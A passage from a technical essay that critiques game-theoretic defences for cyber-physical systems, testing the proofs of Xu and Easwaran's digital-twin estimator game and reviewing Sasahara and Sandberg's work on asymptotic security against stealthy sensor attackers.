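The belief threshold $\bar{\mu}_k$ can depend on which state variables differ between the two estimates, but not on the size of the difference, because doubling $\varphi_k$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four. Suppose the state consists of a position and a speed, false rejections have weight 1 for both, and false acceptances have weight 4 for position and 1 for speed. If the estimates differ only in position, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If they differ only in speed, it is 50%. At a belief of 35%, the twin rejects the first report but accepts the second. An attacker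 who chooses the report can therefore also influence the threshold.

The threshold is constant only if the two matrices are proportional. If $Q_1 = cQ_0$, the difference cancels and the threshold is $1/(1+c)$. Conversely, suppose the threshold has the same value $t$ for every possible difference. Then

$$\varphi^\top\big[(1-t)Q_0 - tQ_1\big]\varphi = 0 \quad\text{for every } \varphi.$$

This is possible for symmetric weighting matrices only if the expression in square brackets is zero, so $Q_1$ must equal $\frac{1-t}{t}Q_0$. The condition always holds with a single state variable, as for the cart.

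Xu and Easwaran add the rule that the twin rejects every report with the result 2, whatever its belief. The payoffs do not imply this rule. With a constant threshold of 35% and a belief of 10%, accepting gives the twin a lower expected loss, however far apart the two estimates are. The rule limits how far a single accepted report can be from the twin's estimate.

The belief at step $k$ uses detection results only up to step $k-1$. An acceptable report and a suspect one therefore lead to the same decision when they arrive. They differ in how they change the belief for the next step:

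$$\frac{\mu_{k+1}}{1-\mu_{k+1}} = \frac{\mu_k}{1-\mu_k}\times\frac{\sigma(q_k\mid\text{malicious})}{\sigma(q_k\mid\text{honest})},$$

where σ is the probability that a type of estimator produces the result. This formula treats each result as independent of earlier ones once the type is known. In practice, estimation errors last for several steps. For the cart with the protected sensor from the example, successive differences between the estimates have a correlation of 0.56, so suspect results tend to come in clusters.

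### Three best responses and a claimed equilibrium

According to the paper's first proposition, the rule above is the twin's best response. The twin accepts if the result is 0 or 1 and the belief does not exceed the threshold, and rejects otherwise.

The second describes the honest estimator. Since it always reports the Kalman estimate, it does not choose its detection results, and noise alone determines how often each one occurs. Let $F(\rho)$ be the probability that a chi-square variable with as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables is at most $\rho$. The honest estimator then produces the results with these probabilities:

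$$\Pr(0)=F(\rho_1),\qquad \Pr(1)=F(\rho_2)-F(\rho_1),\qquad \Pr(2)=1-F(\rho_2).$$

According to the third proposition, a malicious estimator produces an acceptable result with probability $F(\rho_1)$ and a suspect one with probability $1-F(\rho_1)$. It never sends a report with the result 2, because that report would certainly be rejected and its payoff would be zero. Within each permitted range, it chooses the report with the largest expected squared error. It must therefore know what result any report would produce, and Xu and Easwaran assume that both players know this.

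In this game, the attacker wants to send suspect reports as often as possible because they do more damage. But sending them too often raises the twin's belief that the estimator is compromised. Suppose that belief starts at 10%, and the twin rejects all reports once it passes 35%. Honest reports are suspect 4.9% of the time, while the attacker sends suspect reports in 20% of steps, and the twin uses both rates to update its belief. One suspect report multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.20/0.049, or about 4.1, which raises the belief to 31%. If the next report is also suspect, the belief reaches 65%, and the twin starts to reject all reports.

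To avoid this, the attacker matches the honest estimator's probability of producing a result other than 0. Xu and Easwaran conclude in their first theorem that the game has a unique pooling equilibrium, in which both types use the strategies above and the twin follows its rule. They state that the twin's belief then stays constant, at or below the threshold, after every detection result, so the twin keeps accepting reports from an attacker it never identifies. The two types' probabilities differ slightly because only the honest estimator produces the result 2, and whether this still counts as pooling must be checked when testing the proof.

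### The claimed limit on the damage

The second theorem concerns the physical process. Xu and Easwaran measure its performance by a long-run average cost that combines deviations of the state with control effort. Let $\Delta J$ be the increase in this cost when a stealthy attacker replaces the honest estimator. The theorem states that

$$\Delta J \le c_1\Big[\operatorname{tr}\tilde{P} + \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_\varphi)\big(F(\rho_1)\rho_1 + (1-F(\rho_1))\rho_2\big)\Big] - c_0\operatorname{tr}\hat{P}.$$

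Here $\operatorname{tr}\tilde{P}$ and $\operatorname{tr}\hat{P}$ are the total error variances of the twin's and the honest estimator's estimates. $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_\varphi)$ is the largest variance of the normal difference in any direction. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ depend on the controller and the cost weights.

The first term reflects the twin's inaccuracy, since an attacker who stays close to the twin's estimate can still be far from the truth. The second term reflects how far a report may deviate from that estimate. The bound is constant, so Xu and Easwaran conclude that the system remains stable and that the attacker cannot drive it to an arbitrary point, even with unlimited time.

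The bound also suggests how to choose the lower threshold. In their simulation, with four state variables, the thresholds are 9.49 and 18.47, and the expression in the inner brackets is 9.9. This is the mean of $\chi_k^2$ if the attacker always reports at the edge of the permitted range. With an honest estimator, the mean is 4, so the root-mean-square distance between the attacker's reports and the twin's estimate is about 1.6 times as large.

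Raising the lower threshold until 99% of honest reports are acceptable increases the expression to 13.3, while lowering it until 80% are acceptable reduces the expression to 8.5. Lowering it further, to 70%, worsens the bound and raises the expression to 9.0, because the honest estimator then produces more suspect reports and the attacker can send them more often without standing out. The lower threshold could therefore be somewhat stricter than in the simulation without causing more automatic rejections, because those depend only on the upper threshold.

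### A simulated robot arm

Xu and Easwaran tested the design on a simulated arm with two links, 0.6 and 0.4 metres long, whose tip had to draw a half circle. The arm's dynamics are nonlinear, so the controller first cancels the nonlinear terms using a model of the arm. This leaves a linear system with four state variables, the position and velocity of the tip in two dimensions. The main sensors measure all four, but the twin receives only the position, from cameras with a protected connection, and must estimate the velocity.

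With four degrees of freedom, 95% of honest reports fall below the lower threshold of 9.49 and 99.9% fall below the upper threshold of 18.47. The twin accepts a report that passes the upper threshold if the probability of honesty is at least 0.65, so the belief threshold is 35%. Because the belief threshold is a single number, the weighting matrices must be proportional. False acceptances weigh about 1.86 times as much as false rejections.

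They simulated three cases and plotted the arm's path, the value of $\chi_k^2$ and the probability of honesty for each:

| Case | What the attacker does | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | nothing | The arm follows the half circle smoothly, the detector is mostly silent and the probability of honesty stays high. |
| Naive attack | pulls the arm off its path without regard to the detector | The detector quickly raises alarms, and the probability of honesty falls to the bottom of the scale. |
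| Stealthy attack | tries to keep $\chi_k^2$ below the lower threshold | The attack has less effect on the arm. |

Another figure compares mean squared errors. Without an attack, the main estimator is much more accurate than the twin, which supports the decision to use its estimate for control. The naive attack causes a large error, and the stealthy attack causes a much smaller one. This agrees with the idea that an attacker must give up some damage to avoid detection.

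The evidence is thin, however. The text gives no numerical values for the errors and mentions no repeated trials, so a reader cannot tell how much the results vary with the noise. It also omits the noise covariances and the sampling time, which are needed to reproduce the figures.

The simulated stealthy attacker is also more cautious than the one in the theorem. It tries to keep every report acceptable, while the equilibrium strategy makes 5% of its reports suspect, so the simulation does not test the equilibrium strategy. Xu and Easwaran also did not run the stealthy attack against an ordinary residual detector, so their figures do not show how much of the reduction in damage is due to the twin.

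## Does the pooling result hold? A test of the digital-twin proof

If Xu and Easwaran's first theorem holds, the defender can never expose the attacker, no matter how long it watches. The checks below are new calculations from the equations printed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, not findings from a published critique. They use the robot-arm simulation's thresholds, or the cart where one state variable is enough.

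### The two types behave differently

In the claimed equilibrium, the two types of estimator produce the three detection results with these probabilities:

| Result | Honest | Malicious | Effect on the odds that the estimator is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (acceptable) | 0.95 | 0.95 | unchanged |
| 1 (suspect) | 0.049 | 0.05 | multiplied by 1.02 |
| 2 (always reject) | 0.001 | 0 | multiplied by 0 |

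Xu and Easwaran define pooling as identical strategies, but these strategies differ. They call strategies that differ without being complete opposites partially separating.

Even a difference of 0.001 adds up. Suppose the twin starts with a belief of 10%. Each suspect result multiplies the odds by 0.050/0.049, so after 79 of them the belief passes the 35% threshold and the twin rejects every report. The attacker produces a suspect result in one step out of twenty, so this takes about 1,600 steps. At 100 steps per second, the attack would last 16 seconds.

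The real clue is the absence of result 2, which the malicious estimator never produces. An honest estimator produces it once in 1,000 steps on average and has only about a 20% chance of going 1,600 steps without it. A zero-alarm attack is detectable in the same way, because it triggers fewer alarms than normal operation would.

Under exact updating, the twin also starts to reject reports from about one in five honest estimators, because they reach 79 suspect results before their first result 2. A malicious estimator never reports result 2, so by Bayes' rule that result proves the estimator is honest, and the twin's belief that it is malicious drops to zero and stays there. Yet result 2 is the most extreme result, and under its decision rule, the twin still rejects the report and alerts the operators.

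The outcome depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Starting belief | Suspect results before the twin rejects everything | Average time for an attacker to reach this point | Share of honest estimators that also reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 197 | 3,900 steps | 2% |
| 10% | 79 | 1,600 steps | 20% |
| 20% | 38 | 760 steps | 46% |
| 30% | 12 | 240 steps | 78% |

(These figures treat successive results as independent, as the paper's update formula does.)

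The proof gets a constant belief by merging results 1 and 2. In the step that derives the attacker's strategy, Xu and Easwaran calculate with the event "any result other than 0", which has a probability of 5% for both types, so observing it does not change the twin's belief. But their theorem claims a constant belief after each of the three results separately, and this is true only for result 0. For the belief to stay constant after results 1 and 2 as well, the twin would have to use the upper threshold to reject a report but ignore, when updating its belief, which threshold the report had passed.

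### The chi-square value carries more information than the result

The twin calculates the exact value of $\chi_k^2$, and its belief threshold is a function of the full difference between the two estimates. Only the belief update discards this information, keeping just which of three results occurred.

A lemma in the same paper explains why the loss is large. The attacker's payoff rises with the distance from the truth, so the best report in each permitted range lies on its outer edge. Xu and Easwaran use this result to bound the damage. The result also means that a malicious estimator produces a chi-square value of exactly 9.49 in 95% of steps and exactly 18.47 in the rest.

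With four state variables, 90% of honest values lie between 0.7 and 9.5, and only 0.4% fall within 0.1 of either threshold. A single value that close to the lower threshold multiplies the odds of an attack by about 230, which raises a belief of 10% to 96%. A twin that updated on the value itself would therefore expose this attacker in one step instead of 1,600.

The conclusion holds even if the values are not exact. Honest values average 4, while the attacker's average 9.9. Over ten independent steps, the average of the honest values has a standard deviation of only 0.9. Correlation between successive steps increases this standard deviation, but a somewhat longer record compensates.

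In *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2021) make the same objection to alarm counting in general. Their detector tracks the difference between each chi-square value and the one before it. In normal operation these differences average zero, have a variance of four times the number of sensors, and change sign at a predictable rate. The attacker in the digital-twin theorem would repeat the previous value in about nine steps out of ten, which hardly ever happens by chance.

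*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), lists another test of this kind, which estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between recent residuals and normal ones. An attacker who had to keep the whole distribution normal would be limited to an average chi-square value of 4. The theorem therefore overestimates the damage when the defender monitors the full values.

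### Why would the attacker hold back?

Even if the twin uses only the merged results, the strategies must still be best responses to each other, and the attacker's strategy is not a best response.

The payoff in the paper covers a single round. While the belief is below the threshold, the twin accepts both acceptable and suspect reports. A suspect report can lie further from the twin's estimate, with a scaled squared distance of up to 18.47 instead of 9.49, so it gives the attacker a higher payoff. A player randomises only between equally good options, so the mixture of 95% and 5% cannot be a best response.

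Xu and Easwaran attribute the attacker's restraint to the risk of later rejection. This motive is sensible, but the one-round payoff leaves it out. A model that included it would add up the attacker's payoffs over many rounds and calculate how much future acceptance is worth in the current round.

The update formula also contains the probabilities with which the attacker produces each result, and in the proof the belief starts to move as soon as the attacker changes them. But the twin observes only the results, so it has to calculate with the probabilities it expects. If it expects perfect imitation and merges results 1 and 2, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief stays the same whatever the attacker does. The merged version therefore fails as an equilibrium too, because the constant belief removes the attacker's only reason to imitate, which is to keep the belief from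 rising.

In their five-sentence uniqueness proof, Xu and Easwaran argue that the twin and the honest estimator already play their best strategies, and that the attacker cannot change its strategy because the belief would no longer be constant. This assumes that the belief is constant in every equilibrium. To establish uniqueness, they would have to rule out equilibria in which the belief changes, and they don't look for any.

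A small change to the timing produces a partially separating equilibrium, like the third case of the sensor game. In the paper, the belief at each step depends only on earlier results. Suppose instead that the twin also takes the current result into account before it decides, that the game lasts one round, and that the twin still always rejects after result 2. The starting belief is 10%. If the twin expected an attacker to send only suspect reports, a suspect report would raise its belief to 69% and it would reject. The attacker would then switch to acceptable reports. If the twin expected an attacker to send only acceptable reports, it would trust suspect ones, and the attacker would switch back to those. In equilibrium both sides randomise, and the belief after a suspect report is exactly 35%.

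The result also depends on the starting belief, which is an input to the game. The theorem states that the equilibrium belief is at or below the threshold, as if the equilibrium determined it. If the starting belief is 50%, the twin rejects every report and the attacker's payoff is zero whatever it sends. In a single round, every attack strategy is then a best response, so the equilibrium is not unique.

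Work on related games shows that a full answer involves considering several cases. Pawlick and colleagues had to consider five ranges of the prior, and found both pooling and partially separating equilibria. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study honeypots in cyber-physical systems and fix the behaviour of normal nodes in advance. Even with this simplification, they obtain three kinds of equilibrium, depending on the share of honeypots.

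### Does the attacker know the twin's estimate?

To place a report exactly on a threshold, the attacker must know the twin's estimate at that moment. Xu and Easwaran assume the attacker knows it when they let both players know which result any report would produce. But the twin calculates its estimate from the protected readings, so whether the attacker can know it depends on what "protected" means.

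The paper proposes message authentication codes or digital signatures. NIST's definition of a *message authentication code (MAC)* covers a message's authenticity and integrity but not its secrecy, so an eavesdropper can still read an authenticated message if it is unencrypted. The assumption is consistent with the proposed design, but it would fail if the defender also encrypted the channel.

Research on sensor attacks usually makes a similar assumption, that the attacker knows the controller's internal state from the start. Umsonst and Sandberg (2020), in *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks*, ask when an attacker could obtain this state. Their attacker knows the full model and reads every sensor message, but not the control commands. They prove that this attacker can reconstruct the state perfectly in the long run if the controller is stable when considered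 on its own, but not if it is unstable. An unstable controller is a good defence only for certain processes, so they also propose adding uncertainty to the controller's input. They test their results on a simulated three-tank system.

An unknown starting state cannot keep the twin's estimate hidden either, because its influence on the filter soon fades. For the cart with the protected sensor from the previous section, that influence shrinks by 39% per step and is below 1% after ten steps. The estimate can therefore stay hidden only if the readings are secret.

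Encryption would make an attacker much less certain of the result. For the cart, an acceptable report can lie at most 2.46 from the twin's estimate. An attacker who knows that estimate can place a report at exactly this distance. If the attacker knows only the honest estimate and shifts it by 2.46, the report's distance from the twin's estimate varies with the noise. That distance is too large to be acceptable half the time, and it exceeds the upper threshold 9% of the time. The delay from encryption, which is the usual objection to it, would not hold up the controller, because the controller in this design never waits for the protected channel.

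### The bound on the damage

The second theorem limits the increase in the long-run cost of controlling the process. Its proof first bounds the cost under attack by a sum that includes three times the average of $x_k^\top G x_k$, a weighted square of the state. The matrix $G$ combines the weights on state deviations and control effort. Xu and Easwaran set this term of the sum to zero without giving a reason.

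The average of $x_k^\top G x_k$ cannot be zero, because process noise pushes the state away from its target at every step. It is at least $\operatorname{tr}(G\Sigma_w)$, where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the process noise. For the cart, the average is 3.9 even without an attack, so the missing term would be 11.6. Restoring that term does not repair the proof, because the term measures how far the state moves from its target under attack, which is what the theorem is supposed to limit.

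The cart example shows how much the error matters. With equal weights on position and control effort, the feedback gain is 0.618, as in the background section. Suppose the twin knows the commands the controller applies, and the attacker follows the theorem's strategy, choosing deviations from the twin's estimate that are unrelated to the twin's error.

| Noise of the protected sensor relative to the main one | Cost under attack: claimed limit | Cost under attack: actual | Increase in cost: claimed limit | Increase in cost: actual |
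|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.96 | 10.77 | 7.51 | 7.53 |
| 10 times | 42.2 | 50.2 | 41.8 | 46.9 |

The claimed limit on the cost under attack is well below the true value in both cases. With the better sensor, the limit on the increase is almost right, but only because the proof also underestimates the normal cost, giving 0.45 instead of 3.24. With the noisier sensor, the two errors don't offset each other, and the actual increase exceeds the limit by 12%.

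(The proof has another slip, which does not affect the cart. When it completes the squares, it divides by the largest eigenvalue of $G$ where the inequality needs the smallest. With several state variables this can make the limit too low.)

The twin's own filter has a further problem. As noted in the previous section, its equation assumes a controller that acts on the twin's estimate. Xu and Easwaran use the same assumption to calculate the filter's gain, which makes the gain too small. They treat the controller's stabilising effect as if it also reduced the estimation error, but a known command moves the process and the prediction by the same amount, which leaves the error unchanged.

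The consequences can be serious for an unstable process. With $A = 1.1$ and the other values of the cart example unchanged, the printed formula gives a gain of 0.09. If the controller then acted on the twin's estimate, as it might after a rejection, the twin's error would grow by 1.2% per step. With the correct gain of 0.48, the error would shrink by 38% per step. The claim of guaranteed stability therefore fails for the filter as printed, but the repair is simple because the twin receives every report and can work out the command that an uncompromised controller will apply.

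### The best case for the model

The model is easier to defend as an approximation. Many operators see alarms, not chi-square values, and judge a system by how often the alarms occur. To such an operator, an estimator whose reports are flagged 5% of the time looks normal. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible without changing the alarm rate will use the whole 5%, as in the theorem.

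On this reading, the 5% is a constraint imposed by the defender's monitoring and no longer the result of a Bayesian update. This also explains why the attacker holds back, since a higher alarm rate would lead to an investigation under a policy the defender has set in advance. Much of the field works with similar constraints. Anand and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that raises no alarm. As a worst-case benchmark, they assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, but they acknowledge that real attackers may know much less.

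Merging results 1 and 2 may even be prudent. The belief calculation with three results assumes that an honest estimator produces result 2 with a probability of exactly 0.001 per step. Engineers rarely know such a small probability accurately, especially if the noise has heavy tails, as in the water-tank simulations of Feng and colleagues. A defender who doubts this figure has good reason not to rely on missing alarms as evidence.

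An alarm-rate monitor can enforce the constraint only roughly, because its estimate of the alarm rate fluctuates. Bonczek and Bezzo use a running estimate that moves a small fraction of the way towards each new observation. If that fraction is 1/100 and the true rate is 5%, their formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Reducing the fraction to 1/1000 lowers the standard deviation to 0.5 points, but the monitor then takes ten times as long to react.

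This defence weakens the theorem, because it reduces the game to an optimisation problem for the attacker against a fixed and rather simple defender. A twin that already has the chi-square values could easily do better than that defender. The result describes what an attacker can do to operators who count alarms, but does not show that an attacker can hide from a defender who uses all the evidence.

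### What the protected channel still guarantees

The most useful part of the design does not depend on the game. The twin rejects any report beyond the upper threshold, so an accepted report always lies in a known region around an estimate that the attacker cannot alter. If the twin's error is bounded, the mean-square error of every accepted report is bounded too.

A correct limit on the cost follows from a standard identity of linear-quadratic control. As long as the state does not grow without limit,

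$$J = J^* + \mathbb{E}\big[(m_k-x_k)^\top M (m_k-x_k)\big],$$

where $J^*$ is the long-run cost if the controller knew the state exactly, and the matrix $M$ depends only on the process and the cost weights. For the cart, $J^*$ is 1.62 and $M$ is 1. The twin's root-mean-square error is 1.60, and an accepted report lies at most 4.13 from its estimate, so the root-mean-square error of accepted reports is at most 5.73. The cost therefore rises by at most about 31, whatever strategy the attacker chooses and whatever the twin believes. This assumes that the twin knows the applied commands and that the controller switches to the twin's estimate after a rejection.

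That limit is loose, about four times the increase in the table for the same sensor. But it does not depend on equilibrium or secrecy, and it also holds for an unstable process if the twin's filter has the correct gain.

Research on occasional authentication supports the same conclusion. Jovanov and Pajic prove a limit for stealthy attacks that does not involve the defender's beliefs. In the adaptive cruise control example in *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), authenticating every fourth measurement greatly reduces the error a stealthy attacker can cause, though not to zero. With no authentication, the error can grow without bound.

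## Repeated play: what the attacker can learn about the defender

Xu and Easwaran's attacker knows the twin's decision rule and its estimate from the start. An attacker facing a real defender might have to learn them over many rounds. In most of the games so far the attacker learns nothing about the defender's strategy, because an equilibrium assumes that each side already knows the other's. An attacker who knows the rule but not the defender's current belief can try to infer that belief from the defender's reactions. If the attacker doesn't know the strategy either, it can estimate it from how often the defender has taken each action.

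The defender can hide its reactions to make its belief harder to infer, but this does not help against an attacker who can calculate the belief some other way. The defender can also hide part of its rule by switching randomly between alarm thresholds, as *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) proposes.

### Hidden reactions

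Sasahara, Sarıtaş and Sandberg (2020), in *Asymptotic Security of Control Systems by Covert Reaction*, study an attacker who knows the defender's rule but cannot observe the defender's reactions. In their motivating example, two parts of a plant exchange data over a network, and an attacker may be altering the data. The operator also has a secure channel, which costs more or performs worse, and switches to it when an attack seems likely enough. If traffic on the ordinary channel then stops, the attacker knows that the operator is suspicious and can pause the attack until traffic returns. To prevent this, the operator can keep sending data over the ordinary channel while relying only on data from the secure one.

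In the model, a malicious sender decides at each step whether to disturb the system. The defender compares a noisy reading with a simulation of the undisturbed system, updates its belief that the sender is malicious, and chooses a reaction. Sasahara and colleagues' main theorem is that, under five assumptions, any reasonable attack strategy converges to harmless behaviour, so that from some step onwards the attacker does exactly what an honest sender would do. They call this asymptotic security.

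| Assumption | What it requires | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid defence | Every attack changes the state, and the readings always carry some information about the state. | Attacks leave traces. |
| 2. Finite sets | There are finitely many states, readings, actions and reactions. | Attacks cannot become arbitrarily small. |
| 3. Honest preference | An honest sender does best by not interfering. | The defender knows what honest behaviour looks like. |
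| 4. Hidden reactions | The attacker sees the system's inputs and their own actions, but neither the readings nor the reactions. | The attacker can only estimate the belief. |
| 5. Avoiding certainty | Under any reasonable attack strategy, the belief never approaches 1. | The attacks have to stop. |

The first assumption is too weak as printed. It requires positive mutual information between the state and the reading, which means only that the readings depend on the state in some way. Suppose a tank can be empty, half full or full, and its sensor distinguishes empty from the other two levels but not half full from full. The readings carry information about the state, yet an attack that turns "half full" into "full" cannot be detected from them. The proof requires that any two states produce different distributions of readings. With only two states, as in the paper's numerical example, the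 printed assumption is enough.

The fourth assumption also requires that the reactions not affect anything the attacker can see, so in this model they do not feed back into the system's state. Sasahara and colleagues leave reactions with such feedback to future work.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The attacker needs to estimate the defender's belief to choose an action. The defender calculates that belief from the readings and a guess about the attacker's strategy, because a reading is suspicious only if an attacker would be likely to cause it. The attacker must therefore estimate the defender's guess too. A sensible guess depends on what the defender thinks the attacker believes, and so on without end.

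Sasahara and colleagues end this chain by having the attacker assume that the defender has guessed the attacker's strategy correctly. The attacker then estimates the defender's belief as the average belief that this strategy would produce. A strategy counts as reasonable if each action is a best response to the defender's reaction, and that reaction is a best response to the action and the estimated belief.

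In the numerical example, the state is 0 or 1, an attack flips it, and the sensor reports it correctly 55% of the time. The defender starts with a belief of 0.15. Suppose the malicious sender attacks and the defender expects a malicious sender to do so. With probability 0.55 the reading disagrees with the simulation, and the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.15\times0.55}{0.15\times0.55+0.85\times0.45}\approx 0.177.$$

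With probability 0.45 the reading agrees with the simulation, and the defender's belief falls to 0.126. The attacker cannot see which outcome occurred, but can calculate the average belief, 0.55 × 0.177 + 0.45 × 0.126, or about 0.154. The attacker's estimate has risen slightly, although the defender's actual belief may have fallen.

Their key lemma shows that when the sender is malicious, the average estimate of the probability that it is malicious rises after every attack and never falls. Averaged over both types of sender, Bayesian updating does not change the estimate. Readings that raise the estimate are more common when the sender is attacking, so the average goes up in that case. If the malicious sender behaves harmlessly, the readings have the same distribution for both types and the estimate stays the same.

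The lemma relies on the defender correctly predicting whether the malicious sender will attack. If the defender expected an attack at the first step and the malicious sender held back, the average belief would fall to 0.149. An attacker could then sometimes reduce suspicion by holding back unexpectedly, but the assumption that ends the chain of beliefs rules out such surprises.

### When the attacker stops

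In the example, the defender reacts aggressively once its belief reaches 0.85. The attacker gets 3 for attacking and 2 for holding back if the defender reacts mildly, but 0 and 1 if the defender reacts aggressively. The attacker therefore attacks until the estimate of that belief reaches 0.85, then stops for good. Sasahara and colleagues plot the estimate beside two individual paths of the true belief and the average belief over twenty trials. The individual paths go up and down, while the average stays close to the estimate.

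With these numbers, the estimate takes about 280 attacks to reach 0.85. An attacker who maximised their expected payoff would stop after about 170. Attacking gains 1 if the reaction is mild and loses 1 if it is aggressive, and by then a mild reaction is no longer more likely than not. The average belief lags because the belief is still very low on some paths. Replacing the distribution of possible beliefs with its average thus makes the attacker continue for more than a hundred steps at an expected loss. In a sequential equilibrium, the usual concept in economics for games with hidden actions, the attacker would keep track of the full distribution.

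### How much the fifth assumption carries

Suppose the first assumption is repaired so that every attack changes the distribution of the readings by at least a fixed amount. If the attacker never stops for good, there are infinitely many attacks, so the evidence accumulates without limit and the belief approaches 1. The fifth assumption rules this out under a reasonable strategy. Given the other assumptions, it is therefore almost equivalent to the theorem's conclusion that the attacker eventually stops.

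This direct argument also avoids a weak step in the printed proof. The proof shows that the belief would rise by a substantial factor for at least one history of readings. But the attacker's estimate averages over all histories, and that history could be very unlikely.

Whether a rational attacker would avoid making the defender certain of an attack remains open. The attacker in the example does, because attacking a defender who reacts aggressively is worse for them than holding back. If such an attack were worth 1.5 instead of 0, attacking would be better whatever the defender did, so the attacker would never stop. The defender would become certain of the attack but could not deter it. Sasahara and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to derive the fifth assumption from the payoffs. They also note that their attacker considers only the current step and ignores how an attack will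 affect later beliefs, which may be unrealistic.

The example does not support the paper's conclusion that hiding the defender's reactions is "an essential requirement" for resilience, because the attacker's behaviour becomes harmless in the long run even without secrecy. Suppose the attacker could see the defender's belief. They would attack while it was below 0.85 and stop when it first reached that level, after 180 steps on average. From then on, both types of sender would behave identically, so the defender would learn nothing from new readings and its belief would not change. The attacker could not reduce suspicion by behaving harmlessly for a while, because the defender would expect a malicious sender to do that.

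### An attacker who knows everything the defender knows

Sasahara and Sandberg, two of the same researchers, proved a similar theorem without hiding the defender's belief from the attacker in *Asymptotic Security by Model-based Incident Handlers for Markov Decision Processes* (2021). The attacker knows the system model, the defender's decision rule and the data. The defender bases its belief only on the state of the system, which the attacker also sees, so the attacker can calculate the belief exactly. In their example, malicious software has taken over a water tank's controller to make the tank overflow. The defender watches the water level and can respond by analysing logs or sending operators.

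They prove that, if an attacker is present, the belief never falls on average, whatever the attacker does. Because the belief also cannot exceed 1, a standard convergence theorem for random sequences implies that it settles at some value, so an attacker cannot make it swing up and down forever by attacking intermittently.

*Asymptotic Security using Bayesian Defense Mechanism with Application to Cyber Deception* (Sasahara and Sandberg, 2022) proves that the belief cannot settle at zero if the initial belief is positive. A belief of zero would mean that the attacker had fooled the defender completely, a case that Sasahara and Sandberg excluded by assumption in 2021. The logarithm of the belief also never falls on average and cannot rise above zero, so it converges to a finite number, whereas a belief of zero would have a logarithm of minus infinity.

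A related argument limits how likely the attacker is to deceive the defender even temporarily. During an attack, the likelihood of the data without an attack, divided by their likelihood with one, starts at 1 and does not rise on average. The probability that this ratio ever reaches $c$ is therefore at most $1/c$. If the defender initially puts the probability of an attack at 10%, the ratio must reach 11 for that belief to fall to 1%, so the chance of such a fall is at most 9%. For a fall to 0.1%, the limit is 0.9%. No attack strategy can exceed these limits, as long as the defender uses the right model of the system and of the attacker's strategy.

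These results concern only the defender's belief that the sender is an attacker. For the attacker's behaviour to become harmless, every change of action must also change the probabilities of the next state, and the attacker must prefer stopping to letting the defender become certain. Sasahara and Sandberg call payoffs with the second property detection-averse. If the belief settles below 1, new data must eventually stop helping the defender tell an attacker from an honest sender. Given the first condition, this can happen only if both take the same actions.

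In their 2022 paper, Sasahara and Sandberg derive detection aversion from the payoffs in a small example. Each attack has a fixed chance of putting the system into a state that never occurs otherwise, and the defender becomes certain that an attacker is present as soon as it sees that state. The attacker gains 1 for each attack that meets a mild reaction and loses 1 at every step with an aggressive reaction. If the defender becomes certain with probability $q$, the attacker's average payoff over an infinite horizon is $-q$, whereas never attacking gives 0. They leave a general condition for detection aversion as an open problem.

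Averaging over an infinite future gives no weight to damage during any finite period. The theorem shows that the attacker eventually stops, but not when or how much harm they do first. A system could therefore overflow every day for a year and still be secure in this sense.

Simulations in the 2021 paper give some idea of the time involved. The defender's belief starts at 10%, and the defender reacts once it reaches 50%. In the first case, an attack raises the probability of moving from a normal to an abnormal state from 10% to 20%. In the plotted run, the attacker settles into harmless behaviour after 26 steps, before the belief reaches 50%, so the defender never reacts. In a harder case, an attack raises the same probability only to 15%, and the plot runs to 2,000 steps. With an attack at every step, the belief would take roughly 50 steps to rise from 10% to 50% in the first case and 210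 in the second.

The requirement that every attack affects the state's probabilities also excludes some of the stealthy attacks from earlier sections. The cart's constant sensor error does lasting harm, but the total divergence it causes is only 0.22. On average, this would raise the defender's belief from 10% to about 12%, however long the defender watched. Both papers assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the defender can observe the state directly. Physical systems usually have a continuous range of states and noisy sensors, and the 2022 paper lists extending the model to each of these as future work.

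The economics paper *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies the long-run limits of deception more generally, in games where players observe each other's behaviour only through noisy public signals. It shows that a player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for a strategy that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type.

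### When hidden reactions do help

A defender who has never thought of a particular attack assigns it zero probability, and Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the defender observes, so the guarantee against permanent deception no longer applies. However, the attacker may not know that the defender is unaware of the attack, which makes secrecy valuable.

In the 2022 paper, Sasahara and Sandberg model this case with two types of defender: an aware type that considers an attack possible, and an unaware type that is certain none is taking place. The attacker assigns a probability to each type. Ordinarily this would lead back to the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, so they use a method developed by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in which each player's type comes with a belief about the other player's type. A small table of these beliefs then determines the whole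 chain.

If the defender's reactions affect the system's state, the attacker can gradually learn which type of defender they face. In the simulation, the attacker starts out 80% sure that the defender is aware. An aware defender's aggressive reaction would lower the chance that the system stays in an abnormal state during an attack from 60% to 40%. The attacker sees no such change, concludes that the defender is unaware, and eventually attacks at every step.

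In a second simulation, the defender may choose only reactions that leave the state's behaviour unchanged, such as analysing network logs or raising an alarm inside the control room. The attacker can learn nothing about the defender's type from these, so the 80% never changes. The attacker eventually stops, even though the defender has never suspected anything. Sasahara and Sandberg prove that this result holds in general if the attacker is sure enough that the defender is aware, and if the attacker loses at least a fixed amount by continuing against an aware defender. They do not calculate how sure the attacker must be. In the simulation, the attacker gains at most 2 by attacking if the reaction is mild and loses 3 if it is aggressive, so for a single step a 40% chance of an aggressive reaction is enough to deter the attacker.

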